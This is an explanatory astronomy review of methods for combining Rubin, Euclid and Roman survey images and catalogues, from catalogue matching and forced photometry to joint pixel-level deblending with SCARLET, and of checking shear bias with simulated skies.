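Matching can also give wrong colours for a galaxy with no close neighbours. If one team measures only the bright centre and another measures the whole galaxy, the difference between their brightness measurements is not a true colour. *Rubin-Euclid Derived Data Products* (Guy, Cuillandre and colleagues, 2022), a report by a working group from both projects, concluded that two independent catalogues cannot give photometric redshifts accurate enough for the surveys' main cosmology goals.

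### Forced photometry

*CANDELS Multiwavelength catalogs* (2013), a paper from a Hubble survey of distant galaxies, describes a common form of forced photometry that uses a program called TFIT. TFIT cuts each galaxy out of the sharp image and blurs the cut-out to match the coarser image. It then finds the brightnesses at which the blurred cut-outs together best reproduce the coarser image.

For the example pair, the space image supplies the two positions, so only the two brightnesses in Rubin's image are unknown. The fit recovers 60 and 40 on average, but with more noise than for isolated galaxies, because light near the middle could belong to either. For point-like sources, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) blur and even background noise, the error on each brightness grows by a factor of

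1/√(1 − *r*²), where *r* = exp(−*d*²/4*s*²)

Here *d* is the separation and *s* is the width of the blur, which equals the full width at half maximum divided by 2.355. The overlap between the two blurred images is *r*, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For Rubin, *s* is about 0.30 arcseconds and *r* is about 0.78, so the errors grow by a factor of about 1.6. With a blur of 0.15 arcseconds, they hardly grow.

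If Rubin could measure an isolated galaxy to within 2 units, it could measure each galaxy in this pair to within about 3.2. For the brighter galaxy, that is an error of 0.06 magnitudes, compared with 0.55 from matching. The advantage shrinks for closer pairs. At a separation of 0.1 arcseconds, the errors would be more than four times those for isolated galaxies.

The method also depends on good alignment. If the space telescope's coordinates were off by 0.03 arcseconds relative to Rubin's, in the direction from the brighter galaxy to the fainter one, the fit would give brightnesses of about 68 and 31 instead of 60 and 40. The total would still be nearly right, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. *Joint Survey Processing of LSST, Euclid and WFIRST* (2019), which asked the US decadal survey to back joint processing, listed mismatched positions among the problems to solve. TFIT can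 correct for small distortions by shifting its blurred cut-outs slightly.

A more basic weakness is that the program only measures objects on the list it receives. If the fainter galaxy is very blue, Roman might not detect it in the near-infrared. A fit using only the brighter galaxy's position would then give that galaxy about 91 units, which is 0.45 magnitudes too bright and hardly better than matching catalogues.

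The background is also a problem. *CANDELS Multi-wavelength Catalogs* (2013), a paper on another field in the same Hubble survey, explains that its team subtracted the background before running TFIT because fitting the background and the galaxies together would have made the brightnesses of faint galaxies much less certain.

Guy and colleagues describe a version of forced photometry in which each team measures its own images at positions supplied by the other, so neither has to share its images. They expect this to take little extra computing, but warn that differences in pixel size, blur and measuring area could cause large systematic errors. Running one program on both sets of images would reduce those errors, but would require access to both sets.

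### The GOODS precedent

The Great Observatories Origins Deep Survey (GOODS) used forced photometry in the 2000s to combine images from the Hubble and Spitzer space telescopes. Hubble's images had a blur of about 0.11 arcseconds and Spitzer's 1.7 to 1.9, a ratio of about 16. The ratio between Rubin and Euclid or Roman is only about five, so the mismatch in GOODS was harder to handle. But GOODS covered only 330 square arcminutes, less than half the area of the full Moon. Guy and colleagues expected Rubin and Euclid to share about 9,000 square degrees, roughly 100,000 times as much sky.

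In *A Detailed Study of Photometric Redshifts for GOODS-South Galaxies* (2010), Dahlen, Mobasher and colleagues used TFIT on the southern half of the GOODS survey. They took each galaxy's position and shape from a Hubble image, then measured its brightness in the other Hubble filters and in ground-based and Spitzer images. With 12 filters, they estimated redshifts for 32,505 objects. For the 1,280 galaxies they checked against reliable spectra, the typical error was 0.04 × (1 + *z*), excluding the 3.7% with errors above 0.15 × (1 + *z*).

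Among the brighter galaxies with spectra, leaving out all the infrared images raised the share of gross errors from 2.1% to 5.5%.

But forced photometry did not put the cameras on the same brightness scale. In the ground-based near-infrared images and Spitzer's two shorter-wavelength bands, the measurements differed by about 0.1 magnitude from the predictions of the fitted galaxy models. Dahlen and colleagues used the galaxies with spectra to correct for this. Astronomers combining Rubin with Euclid or Roman will need a similar correction.

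Rau and colleagues say that GOODS had less scatter in its photometry and fewer gross redshift errors than simple catalogue matching would have given. *How Do Star-Forming Galaxies at Z>3 Assemble Their Masses?* (2011) describes a more direct test of the photometry, in which the team added artificial galaxies of known brightness to the real Hubble and Spitzer images, then measured them both with TFIT and by adding up the light in a fixed area. The team concluded that TFIT worked well for faint, distant galaxies. The redshift check is less informative about such galaxies, because 87% of its galaxies were brighter than magnitude 24.5 and the catalogue includes much fainter ones.

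### Joint pixel-level processing

In joint pixel-level processing, a program can find objects that one survey missed. If the blue galaxy is missing from Roman's list, a fit with one galaxy leaves unexplained light on one side of Rubin's object. The program can add a second galaxy and test whether the fit improves. This works only if Rubin's image is deep enough for the leftover light to stand out from the noise.

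The joint fit does not remove the 1.6-fold increase in Rubin's errors, which comes from Rubin's blur. Its main advantage over forced photometry is that it uses both surveys to determine which objects exist and what shapes they have. Rau and colleagues say forced photometry of Rubin's images using Roman's positions would achieve part of the gain for weak lensing, but would omit all the information about galaxy shapes in Rubin's deep images.

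Joint processing could also improve Rubin's images. Air bends blue light slightly more than red, so an object's apparent position depends on its spectrum and its height above the horizon. Rubin's team plans to model this effect pixel by pixel. Guy and colleagues estimate that Euclid's sharp images could make the correction up to twice as good, mainly in Rubin's two bluest filters.

The typical failure is that an error in one survey spreads to the combined result. If the program uses a slightly wrong PSF for Rubin, it may compensate by changing its estimate of a galaxy's shape or colour, and the Roman measurements of that galaxy will then be wrong too. Rau and colleagues note that a joint shear catalogue could contain an error that neither survey's own catalogue has, and that astronomers have no shared tools for tracing its source.

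This method also takes the most resources. Guy and colleagues thought that separating overlapping objects in both surveys' images might take a few times as much computing as the two projects had already planned. *Joint Survey Processing of Euclid, Rubin and Roman* (2020) estimated the labour for all three surveys at 204 work-years, with about 140 for core processing and the rest for the survey projects and the wider community.

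### What each scientific case needs

The table shows the simplest method likely to be enough for each case, based mainly on assessments by Rau and colleagues and by Guy and colleagues.

| Scientific case | Simplest method likely to be enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stars well away from the Milky Way's plane | Catalogue matching | Few stars overlap |
| Distances to asteroids visible in single exposures | Catalogue matching | Positions and accurate times are enough |
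| Supernova brightness over time | Forced photometry | Faint measurements and non-detections matter |
| Redshifts of well-separated galaxies | Forced photometry | Colours need consistent measurements |
| Very distant galaxies missing from visible-light images | Forced photometry, with image cut-outs | Astronomers need a limit on the missing light |
| Black holes feeding at the centres of galaxies | Forced photometry for total brightness, joint processing to separate the centre | The galaxy's starlight mixes with the light from the centre |
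| Solar-system bodies too faint for single exposures | Joint processing | Astronomers must add images along possible paths |
| Crowded stars in the Milky Way's plane | Joint processing | Matches are ambiguous and Rubin's photometry is unreliable |
| Very faint, diffuse galaxies | Joint processing | The background needs consistent treatment |
| Weak lensing | Joint processing | Shapes, colours and blending affect one another |

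The entry for crowded stars is debatable. Rau and colleagues say these stars need joint processing, but they also describe applying Roman's catalogue to Rubin's pixels, which is close to forced photometry. Because stars have no shapes to fit, a careful forced fit of all the stars in a patch might achieve much of the gain from joint processing.

Guy and colleagues recommended starting with the simpler products. They ranked exchanging position lists above producing a full catalogue from joint processing. For weak lensing, they wanted joint shape measurements in the deep fields early, but put the general joint shape analysis in the last group of products.

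### Are catalogues good enough?

Abbott, Aguena and colleagues (2023), in *DES Y3 + KiDS-1000*, have already combined results from two weak-lensing surveys without going back to the images. They used shape catalogues from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), covering 4,143 square degrees, and the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), covering 777, to measure *S*₈, which describes how clumpy matter is. It equals *σ*₈√(*Ω*<sub>m</sub>/0.3), where *σ*₈ measures how much the density of matter varies from place to place and *Ω*<sub>m</sub> is matter's share of the universe's energy density.

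The joint result was 0.790, with an uncertainty of about 2%, compared with 0.802 from DES alone and 0.763 from KiDS alone. The joint value is 1.7 standard deviations below the one expected from the Planck satellite's measurements of the early universe, and the team counted this as agreement.

Each team kept its own corrections for errors in shear and redshift, and the joint analysis did not calibrate them against each other. Rau and colleagues say this was because the work was not part of either team's job. Abbott and colleagues also called it "beyond the scope", but they added a scientific reason. Many specialists thought that comparing the shape measurements pixel by pixel was not worthwhile, because both teams had already tested their methods on realistic simulated images.

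That was a reasonable position for surveys of this precision. When Abbott and colleagues applied the two teams' analysis methods to the same data, *S*₈ changed by 0.033 for DES and 0.044 for KiDS, two to three times the uncertainty of the joint result. The changes came largely from different assumptions about how galaxies align with their surroundings and how matter clumps on small scales. Processing the images jointly would not settle those differences.

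In *A Unified Catalog-level Reanalysis of Stage-III Cosmic Shear Surveys* (2022), Longley, Chang and colleagues also worked from catalogues. They applied the same analysis to earlier DES data, KiDS and the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, found the three consistent, and measured *S*₈ to within 1.6–1.9%. They did not remeasure any shapes or redshifts, and encouraged others to repeat the work from the images. They also noted that an earlier study of four surveys had uncovered mistakes such as wrongly defined angular bins. Comparing catalogues can therefore catch errors in the later analysis, but it may miss image-processing errors that the surveys share.

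We can learn little about blending from the DES and KiDS result, because the two surveys mostly cover different sky. Abbott and colleagues removed the shared area from the DES data to avoid counting the same sky twice, so they never had to match a galaxy in one survey to the same galaxy in the other. That matching goes wrong in the two-galaxy example, and Rubin and Roman astronomers cannot avoid it, because they want to combine measurements of the same galaxies.

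Rubin also needs to be more precise. The uncertainty in the shear calibration was just under 1% for DES and 1–2% for KiDS. That is tolerable when measuring *S*₈ to within 2%, but Rubin's cosmologists hope to measure such quantities to better than 1%.

Catalogues are therefore not good enough for Rubin's most demanding cosmology, but the evidence for moving from catalogues to forced photometry is stronger than the evidence for moving from forced photometry to joint processing. Rau and colleagues do not estimate how much more precise joint processing would make a lensing result. Astronomers could find out by applying both methods to the same galaxies in one of the shared deep fields, before anyone pays to process the whole overlap.

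## Building one model of the sky from all the images

Astronomers already have software for most steps of joint pixel-level processing. The remaining difficulty is largely that the cameras differ in pixel size, blur and typical faults.

For a patch of sky 100 arcseconds across in the Euclid Deep Field South, the three surveys' coadds contain about five million pixel values, with three Roman filters included. Rubin's pixels are 0.2 arcseconds wide, so its image of the patch has 500 × 500 pixels in each of six filters. Euclid's pixels are 0.1 arcseconds wide in visible light and 0.3 in the near-infrared, and Roman's are 0.11. The area that Rubin and Euclid share contains more than 11 million such patches.

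### Preparing the images

The program first has to fetch the images, along with a mask of the bad pixels, a noise map and a model of the PSF for each one. Rau and colleagues suggest that a team could download these data from each survey's archive, process them at any convenient computing centre and send the results to the most suitable archive. One of Roman's science teams already works this way with simulated images. But the archives have no standard way of supplying the masks, noise maps and PSFs, so each group has to write its own software to collect them.

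The next step is to give every pixel an accurate position on a common grid. Astronomers do this by matching stars in the images to a reference catalogue such as Gaia's. They must also correct for the stars' motion, because the surveys take their images years apart. A star that drifts by 0.05 arcseconds a year moves 0.25 arcseconds in five years, which is more than two of Euclid's visible-light pixels. Without this correction, a program might list one star as two.

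The surveys' brightness scales also have to agree. Each camera counts light in its own units, and each survey team uses stars of known brightness to work out a conversion factor, called the zero point. The measured brightness of a star with a known spectrum should then be correct in every filter of every survey. If one survey consistently measures stars as 1% too bright, its zero point is probably wrong.

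The program then has to ignore each instrument's artefacts. Infrared detectors can retain a faint ghost of a bright star from an earlier exposure, which astronomers call persistence. Energetic particles leave round blotches known as snowballs, and stray light can brighten part of an image. Rau and colleagues argue that only the team that runs a camera knows its faults well enough to mark them reliably. They want the teams to agree on one set of fault codes for all the surveys. Without such a code, a persistence ghost in a Roman image could pass for a very red galaxy that Rubin cannot see. Astronomers can catch the mistake by pointing the telescope slightly differently and taking another exposure. A real galaxy stays at the same place on the sky, while the ghost stays on the same pixels of the detector and fades.

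### Detecting objects and fitting the model

In joint detection, the program adds the images together, giving more weight to the less noisy ones, and looks for groups of pixels that stand out. Suppose each survey's catalogue includes only objects whose signal is at least five times the noise. A faint galaxy whose signal is four times the noise in both Rubin's image and Euclid's would appear in neither catalogue. In the combined image, its signal would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, times the noise, so the program would find it.

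The program then looks for the model of the patch, *m*, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

χ² = Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> [*d*<sub>s,i</sub> − (*R*<sub>s</sub>*P*<sub>s</sub>*m*)<sub>i</sub>]² / *σ*<sub>s,i</sub>²

The model *m* is a set of sharp pictures of the patch, one for each filter, on a fine grid. Each *s* is one survey's image in one filter, and each *i* is a pixel in that image. The camera recorded the brightness *d*<sub>s,i</sub> in that pixel, with noise *σ*<sub>s,i</sub>. The operation *P*<sub>s</sub> blurs the model's picture in the same filter as image *s* with that image's PSF, and *R*<sub>s</sub> resamples the result onto that image's pixels. The square bracket is the difference between the recorded brightness and the brightness expected from the model.

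Dividing by *σ*² gives precise measurements more influence. Suppose one survey measures a star's brightness as 100 ± 2 and another measures it as 104 ± 4 through an almost identical filter. The best fit is 100.8 ± 1.8, closer to the first value. The fit gives the same result whether the surveys differ by chance or because the second survey's zero point is 4% off, and one star is not enough to tell which. With 1,000 such stars, the average difference would be 4 ± 0.14, which would make the zero-point error obvious.

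The sum also helps trace errors. If the model and the noise maps are right, each pixel should contribute an average of about 1 to χ². If Euclid's pixels average 1.0 but Rubin's average 1.3, Rubin's PSF, noise map or calibration is probably wrong, or the model lacks an object that only Rubin can detect. In the leftover light, a bright spot next to a dark one usually means that an object's position in the model is slightly wrong, and a ring around a star suggests a wrong PSF.

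This form of the equation assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the others. Resampling an image breaks that assumption because it mixes neighbouring pixels. The exact equation replaces *σ*² with a table of how the noise in each pixel relates to the noise in every other pixel. For one Rubin image of the example patch, that table would have 62.5 billion entries. Programs often leave the table out, which can make the final uncertainties too small.

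The blurring and resampling are computationally demanding for a similar reason. Written out in full, the combined operation *R*<sub>s</sub>*P*<sub>s</sub> has one number for each pairing of the million pixels in the model with the 250,000 pixels in the Rubin image, or 250 billion numbers for one filter. CosmoStat, a French research group, called the blurring operation "huge" in a slide on combining Euclid and Rubin images.

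If the PSF is the same across the patch and all the images share one grid, a program can blur the model using Fourier transforms, with roughly ten thousand times fewer calculations. But the fit improves the model in hundreds or thousands of small steps, and if each image has its own pixel size and orientation, the program has to resample the model for every image at every step.

### SCARLET

The equation alone is not enough to separate overlapping galaxies, because many different models fit the pixels equally well. A program could move light from one galaxy to its neighbour and still predict the same image. SCARLET, a program that Melchior, Moolekamp and colleagues (2018) introduced in *SCARLET*, reduces this freedom by assuming that each object has the same shape in every filter. It describes the patch as

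*M* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *A*<sub>k</sub> × *S*<sub>k</sub>

where *S*<sub>k</sub> is a picture of object *k* and *A*<sub>k</sub> is a list of its brightnesses, one for each filter. Take three overlapping galaxies in a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, observed in five filters. The data consist of 12,500 numbers. If each galaxy could look completely different in each filter, the model would have 37,500 unknowns, three times as many as the data could fix. With one shape per galaxy, it has about 7,500.

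SCARLET also requires that brightness is never negative, that a galaxy looks the same when turned by 180 degrees, and that it gets fainter from the centre outwards. The program starts from a list of detected objects and roughly estimates their shapes and colours. It then changes the colours slightly to improve the fit, followed by the shapes, and adjusts the result after each change to satisfy these rules. Every tenth round, it also corrects the objects' positions. Large galaxies often have a redder centre than edge, so SCARLET can model them with two or more components that share a centre, instead of just one.

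Melchior and colleagues tested how well the rules suit real galaxies by fitting noise-free images of 799 galaxies that Hubble had observed, one at a time. The typical error in total brightness was 0.39%, even though many of the galaxies had spiral arms or other features that break the rules. They then simulated 10,000 crowded scenes in Rubin's six filters. SCARLET recovered brightnesses, colours and shapes much better than the software then in use for the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey on the Subaru telescope, which separated objects in each filter independently. The test somewhat favoured SCARLET because Melchior and colleagues knew how many objects were in each scene and where they were.

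On a real Subaru image with 33 detected objects, SCARLET's main weakness was handling undetected neighbours. When an object was missing from the list, SCARLET stretched a nearby galaxy towards it in a flat "bridge" of light and gave that galaxy a blend of the two objects' colours. The missing objects showed up in the light left over after the fit, so a program could add them to the list and fit again. A sharp image from Euclid or Roman would put many of them on the list from the start.

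### Adding images of different sharpness

The 2018 version of SCARLET needed all its images on the same pixel grid. Joseph, Melchior and Moolekamp removed that restriction in *Joint survey processing* (2021) by combining the blurring and the resampling into one operation. The model stays on a fine grid, and the program predicts each survey's image directly from it.

In tests on simulated Euclid and Rubin images, this operation reduced interpolation errors at least tenfold compared with the default settings of GalSim, a standard program for simulating galaxy images. Fitting both surveys together also gave more accurate galaxy models than fitting each one separately, by a factor of ten in the best case. The PSFs and positions in simulated images are known exactly, so these tests show only that the method works when those inputs are right.

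The latest version, scarlet2, replaces the fixed rules about shape with a neural network that has learned from images what galaxies usually look like. It can therefore accept a lopsided galaxy or one with spiral arms. It also runs on graphics processors, and it can estimate uncertainties by trying many slightly different models and recording which ones fit. (*Simulation-Based Inference for Probabilistic Galaxy Detection and Deblending*, by Mendoza, Hansen and colleagues (2026), goes further and uses neural networks for detection as well.)

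*Disentangling transients and their host galaxies with scarlet2* (Ward, Melchior and colleagues, 2024) extended the program to objects that change in brightness. The galaxy keeps the same brightness in every exposure, while the brightness of the supernova or other transient can vary. Ward and colleagues agree that subtracting an older image finds transients faster. But subtraction works poorly when the object was already shining in the older image, as a continuously feeding black hole at the centre of a galaxy always is.

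They tested the program on three kinds of data:

- They simulated 45 Rubin-like images of a supernova at several distances from the centre of its galaxy. The program recovered the supernova's brightness correctly even at the very centre. A simpler model, which forced the galaxy to follow a standard mathematical profile, gave wrong brightnesses.
- They fitted about 300 real images of each of 17 stars torn apart by black holes, from the Zwicky Transient Facility in California. The program placed all 17 events at the centres of their galaxies, as expected, though with uncertainties of one to two arcseconds.
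- They fitted about 100 real Subaru images of each of 542 feeding black holes. From the results, they estimated that images of this quality would reveal a black hole more than 0.22 arcseconds from its galaxy's centre.

None of these tests combined a ground-based telescope with a space telescope, but the Subaru test showed why that would help. In very compact galaxies, the program could measure how much the black hole's light varied, but could not separate the black hole's steady light from the starlight. Ward and colleagues expect that a single sharp image from space would often make this possible, and they planned to try it with Hubble images.

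According to a developer's note in the source code of scarlet2, its resampling does not handle one common way of recording how a camera's optics distort positions. Users with such images have to blur the model first, then resample it in a separate step.

### How Euclid already merges ground and space images

Euclid's data processing already combines images from space and from the ground. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Romelli, Kümmel and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which processed 63 square degrees of sky for that release and produced a catalogue of nearly 30 million objects. The ground-based images come from the Dark Energy Survey in the south and from several telescopes in the north, and the team plans to add Rubin's.

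The software divides the sky into square tiles about half a degree across. It resamples all the images of a tile onto one grid with pixels of 0.1 arcseconds and subtracts any remaining background light. It then looks for objects in Euclid's visible-light image and, separately, in the sum of the three near-infrared images. The final list contains everything found in the visible-light image plus objects found only in the near-infrared, which made up about a fifth of the total in one small example. Romelli and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure can miss a red object very close to one that is bright in visible light.

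For each object, the software works out how to blur the sharper images to match the coarser ones. It then measures brightness in several ways, including a newer version of the template fitting that TFIT did for Hubble's surveys. Template fitting can make a clear difference in crowded places. For one galaxy with close neighbours, simple aperture photometry gave a near-infrared magnitude of 19.81 and template fitting gave 19.99, so the aperture measurement was about 18% brighter because it included light from the neighbours. But template fitting is sensitive to errors in the PSF, and aperture measurements were more accurate for bright stars in the near-infrared. Euclid's photometric redshifts used the aperture colours.

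The template fit is a form of the forced photometry described in the previous section. It minimises almost the same sum as the joint fit, but for one image at a time and with the shapes already fixed. Ground-based images therefore do not affect which objects are in Euclid's catalogue or the shapes recorded for them.

Euclid deliberately leaves ground-based images out of detection. It takes all its images of a tile within about an hour, whereas the ground-based exposures may span years, during which stars move. Cosmologists also need to know exactly how galaxies are selected for the sample. A galaxy's shear can slightly affect whether software detects it, and Romelli and colleagues argue that adding other images would cause errors in the shear that nobody could correct later. Anyone who proposes joint detection for weak lensing has to answer this objection.

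The table compares the computing times of these programs. They ran on different hardware and did different amounts of work, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Program and task | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SCARLET, fit (Melchior and colleagues) | Aligned images with similar blur | 0.01 seconds per object and filter |
| Euclid's merging software, all steps (Romelli and colleagues) | One tile, about 120,000 objects | 140 hours on one processor core, or about 4 seconds per object |
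| scarlet2, fit (Ward and colleagues) | 100 small aligned images of four objects | 5.5 minutes on an ordinary processor, 53 seconds on a graphics processor |
| scarlet2, fit (Ward and colleagues) | Similar images, not aligned | 3.5 hours on an ordinary processor |
| scarlet2, full uncertainties (Ward and colleagues) | 100 small aligned images of four objects | 4.5 hours on a graphics processor |

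Calculating full uncertainties is too slow for a whole survey. A billion scenes at 4.5 hours each would take one graphics processor about 500,000 years. Ward and colleagues planned a faster approximation and recommended the full calculation only for objects of special interest. The uncertainties also cover only the sources of error that the program models. Romelli and colleagues warn that the error estimates in Euclid's catalogue account for noise in the images, but not for effects such as light from a neighbouring object.

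### Work on Rubin and Euclid images in 2025 and 2026

Akhaury, Jablonka and colleagues (2025), in *Joint multiband deconvolution for Euclid and Rubin images*, took a different approach from SCARLET. Euclid's broad visible filter covers roughly the same wavelengths as three of Rubin's filters, *r*, *i* and *z*, so Euclid's sharp image should equal a weighted sum of sharp images in those three filters. Nobody has taken those three images, so their program looks for ones that add up to Euclid's image and that, after blurring, also match Rubin's. In the example they show, this worked better than sharpening each Rubin image separately. They submitted the paper in 2024, before Rubin had released any images, so they did not test the method on real Rubin data.

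Jean-Luc Starck, one of the paper's authors, presented this work in October 2025 in a talk called *Pixel-Level Synergy*. By then, real images of part of the Euclid Deep Field South had been released from both Euclid and Rubin. The group's long-term aim is a joint catalogue, which it calls JEUBIN, with Euclid's sharpness and Rubin's colours. But in August 2026, Rau and colleagues wrote that there was no funded programme for joint processing of real data.

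Xiangchong Li of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State set out the most detailed plan for such a programme in *Probing Dark Energy with Precise and Accurate Weak Lensing*, an application for funding from the US Department of Energy's programme for early-career researchers. The funding is unconfirmed. Li would spend 70% of working time on the project for five years, with one postdoctoral researcher.

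Li would put Rubin's images on Euclid's finer pixel grid, detect objects in both surveys at once, and then measure shapes, brightnesses and redshifts from the combined pixels. The answer to Euclid's objection about detection is a method called AnaCal, which Li developed. Cosmologists describe errors in shear as

*g*<sub>obs</sub> = (1 + *m*)*g*<sub>true</sub> + *c*

where *g*<sub>true</sub> is the real shear, *g*<sub>obs</sub> is the measured one, and *m* and *c* are errors (this *m* has nothing to do with the model of the sky). Rubin's cosmologists want *m* to be within 0.3% of zero. The usual way to find *m* is to stretch the images artificially by a known amount, repeat the whole measurement, including the detection, and see how much the result changes. This takes four extra versions of every image. AnaCal instead calculates how each pixel would respond to a small shear and follows that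 response through detection and measurement.

According to Li, this is about 100 times faster and could process all of Rubin's coadds in about 10,000 processor-hours. AnaCal has already run on images from the Subaru survey and on Rubin's preview data, but only separately. Li's team would still have to show that it meets the 0.3% target when the images come from two very different telescopes.

Li would begin with Dark Energy Survey data in place of Rubin's, using about 1,000 square degrees that the survey shares with Euclid's first data release. Li would then use Rubin's first data release and Euclid's second, which overlap on more than 3,000 square degrees. The application dates these releases to June 2028 and March 2029, respectively. The first joint dark-energy result from Rubin and Euclid would come in the fifth year, around 2031. If Euclid's team withheld suitable coadds, Li would detect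 objects in the ground-based images and measure their shapes in Euclid's single exposures.

Li expects at least 50% more usable galaxies than from Rubin alone, 25–40% fewer gross redshift errors beyond about redshift 1, and an at least 25% tighter constraint on changing dark energy. The 50% figure comes from an earlier forecast for combining the two surveys' finished shape measurements of the same galaxies, so cosmologists might get much of this gain by combining catalogues. Li expects joint processing to do better, but has not yet measured by how much.

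### Why the surveys should agree on a grid early

Ward and colleagues' timings are the best available evidence for using a common grid. Images that were not already aligned took 38 times as long to fit, because the program had to keep resampling them during the fit. If Rubin, Euclid and Roman all made their coadds on matching grids, each team would resample its exposures once, as it does anyway, and everyone else could use the results directly. The pixels could still differ in size. If the grids shared tile borders and a map projection, one 0.2-arcsecond Rubin pixel could cover exactly four 0.1-arcsecond Euclid pixels.

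The alternative is to resample finished coadds a second time, which blurs them further. In Romelli and colleagues' Euclid coadds, which had been resampled only once, the PSF was already 30–35% wider than in the original exposures, and about 15% of extra blur came from using a simple interpolation method instead of a more elaborate one. For weak lensing, a team would probably prefer to make new coadds from the original exposures.

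Euclid's tiles would be an obvious starting point for a common standard because they cover nearly the whole sky, including areas Euclid will never observe, and do not depend on where the telescope points. Roman's team could still adopt them, or a compatible set.

Euclid's figures give a rough idea of how much computing a later change would take. At 140 processor-hours per tile, the merging step alone takes about 560 processor-hours per square degree. Repeating it for the roughly 2,000 square degrees that Euclid has released would take about 1.1 million processor-hours, or five days on 10,000 processor cores. The full 14,000 square degrees would take about a month on the same cores.

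The computing needed to change the grid later would be inconvenient but manageable. The extra work for people would probably be a bigger problem. The teams would have to check the new images and catalogues as thoroughly as the old ones, and astronomers who had used the old ones would have to decide whether to repeat their work. This work grows with each data release, which is a reason to settle the grid early even if the computing is manageable. Even with a common grid, the PSFs would still differ, and the program would have to model them.

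### A first trial in the Euclid Deep Field South

Rau and colleagues suggest a trial on this field that would process small cut-outs of Rubin and Roman images together. Guy and colleagues had already recommended in 2022 that funders pay for a study of joint-processing software, and that the two projects test joint detection and deblending on simulations and on real images of the same field.

Computing power should not be an obstacle. The field covers about 23 square degrees, which Euclid's merging software would take roughly 13,000 processor-hours to process at the rate above. A joint fit that took 100 times as long would need 1.3 million processor-hours, only slightly more than repeating the merging for Euclid's latest release would take. A trial could start with Rubin and Euclid images and add Roman's as they arrive.

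Permission to publish may be harder to get. Guy and colleagues foresaw that one project might feel the joint models gave away its particular advantage, such as Euclid's sharpness. They suggested that the teams could then leave the models out of the shared release or make them less sharp or less deep. Rau and colleagues instead want one or a few small fields that anyone can analyse without restriction. Open data would be much more useful for a trial of new software, because outside astronomers could rerun the fit and look for errors the original team missed.

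## Checking the combined measurements against simulated skies

Nobody knows the true shapes of the galaxies in the Euclid Deep Field South, so a trial there cannot show whether the joint measurements are right. A model can fit every pixel well and still give a shear that is 1% too large. To find such errors, astronomers run their software on simulated images, for which they know the true shear.

An undetected error can look like new physics. Several lensing surveys found matter to be one to three standard deviations less clumpy than the Planck satellite's data predict. But Zhang, Li and Hoekstra (2025), in *Blending effects on shear measurement synergy between Euclid-like and LSST-like surveys*, note that the final analysis of the Kilo-Degree Survey differs from Planck by only 0.73 standard deviations, which suggests that systematic errors caused much of the earlier gap. The new surveys should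 reduce random errors about tenfold, so a systematic error of the same size would be much easier to mistake for a discovery.

### How large an error is too large

Cosmologists call the errors *m* and *c* in the previous section's equation, *g*<sub>obs</sub> = (1 + *m*)*g*<sub>true</sub> + *c*, shear bias. A slightly wrong PSF can cause the error *c*, which is the same whatever the true shear is. The error *m* makes every measured shear too large or too small by the same fraction. If *m* is 0.01 and *c* is zero, a true shear of 1% is measured as 1.01%.

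Even an error this small can mislead cosmologists. They mostly work with the lensing power spectrum, which describes how strongly the shear varies on different angular scales. It depends on the square of the shear, so an *m* of 0.01 makes it about 2% too high (1.01² = 1.0201). A cosmologist who did not know about the error would conclude that matter is roughly 1% clumpier than it is. If *m* also differed between near and distant galaxies, matter would seem to have clumped together at the wrong rate over time, which could be mistaken for a change in dark energy.

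*The LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration (DESC) Science Requirements Document* (2018) requires Rubin's dark-energy team to keep the uncertainty in the redshift-dependent part of *m* to no more than 0.003 for the full ten-year survey, which corresponds to about 0.6% in the power spectrum. The goal for the first year of data is 0.013, so an unnoticed *m* of 0.01 would be acceptable at first but more than three times too large by the end. Because the limit applies to the uncertainty, *m* itself can be much larger if the team can correct for it accurately. These limits are for Rubin alone, and a joint analysis with less random scatter would need stricter ones.

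Combining two surveys can produce an *m* that neither has alone. Suppose that in Rubin's images *m* is −0.02 for isolated galaxies and −0.06 for overlapping ones, and that the catalogue contains equal numbers of each. The average is −0.04, so Rubin's team divides the measured shear by 0.96 and gets the right answer. Now suppose a joint catalogue keeps only the galaxies that Euclid also detected, and 80% of these are isolated. The average *m* is now −0.028, so dividing by 0.96 makes the shear about 1.25% too large. To work out the right correction for the joint catalogue, astronomers need simulations in which both telescopes observe the same galaxies.

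### One invented sky, two telescopes

The researchers start with a computer simulation of how matter clumps under gravity. They place galaxies in the clumps, give each one a shape, a colour and a redshift, and calculate how much the matter in front of it distorts its image. They then pass this simulated sky through a model of each telescope. Rubin's model includes the turbulent air, the optics and the camera's sensors, while Roman's includes its optics and infrared detectors. After adding noise, the researchers process the images as if they were real and compare the resulting catalogue with what they put in.

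*A Joint Roman Space Telescope and Rubin Observatory Synthetic Wide-Field Imaging Survey* (Troxel, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large simulation of this kind for Rubin and Roman. *OpenUniverse2024* (Alarcon, Aldoroty and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger one that also includes many kinds of transient.

| | Troxel and colleagues | OpenUniverse2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the wide surveys | 20 square degrees | about 70 square degrees |
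| Galaxies in the invented sky | 33 million | 117 million |
| Stars | 0.2 million | 1.3 million |
| Transients | Supernovae, in Rubin's images only | 1.4 million of ten types, in both telescopes' images |
| Length of Rubin's survey | Five years | Five years |
| Known mistakes | Wrong treatment of dust in Roman's images, too many round galaxies | Rubin exposures too short, mismatched filter data |

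Troxel and colleagues first checked that the two telescope models agreed. They blurred a Roman image to match a Rubin image of the same field, then subtracted one from the other. They found none of the paired bright and dark spots that mismatched positions leave, and the remaining light was consistent with the small difference between the telescopes' filters.

The earlier estimate that 20–30% of Rubin's brighter objects are really two or more objects comes from this simulation. The share depends on how close two objects must be to count as a match. A comparison of real images from the Subaru and Hubble telescopes gave 18%, so the simulated sky seems about as crowded as the real one. In about 12% of the matched groups, Rubin detected an object missing from the Roman list, usually a faint and rather blue galaxy. Forced photometry based only on Roman's list would miss some of these objects.

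For OpenUniverse2024, Alarcon and colleagues used all of Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, shortly before its retirement. They had about six months to prepare. The project produced four million images and about 400 terabytes of public data. In an early test, software for measuring Roman's supernovae recovered the brightness of one fairly bright supernova to within about 1%.

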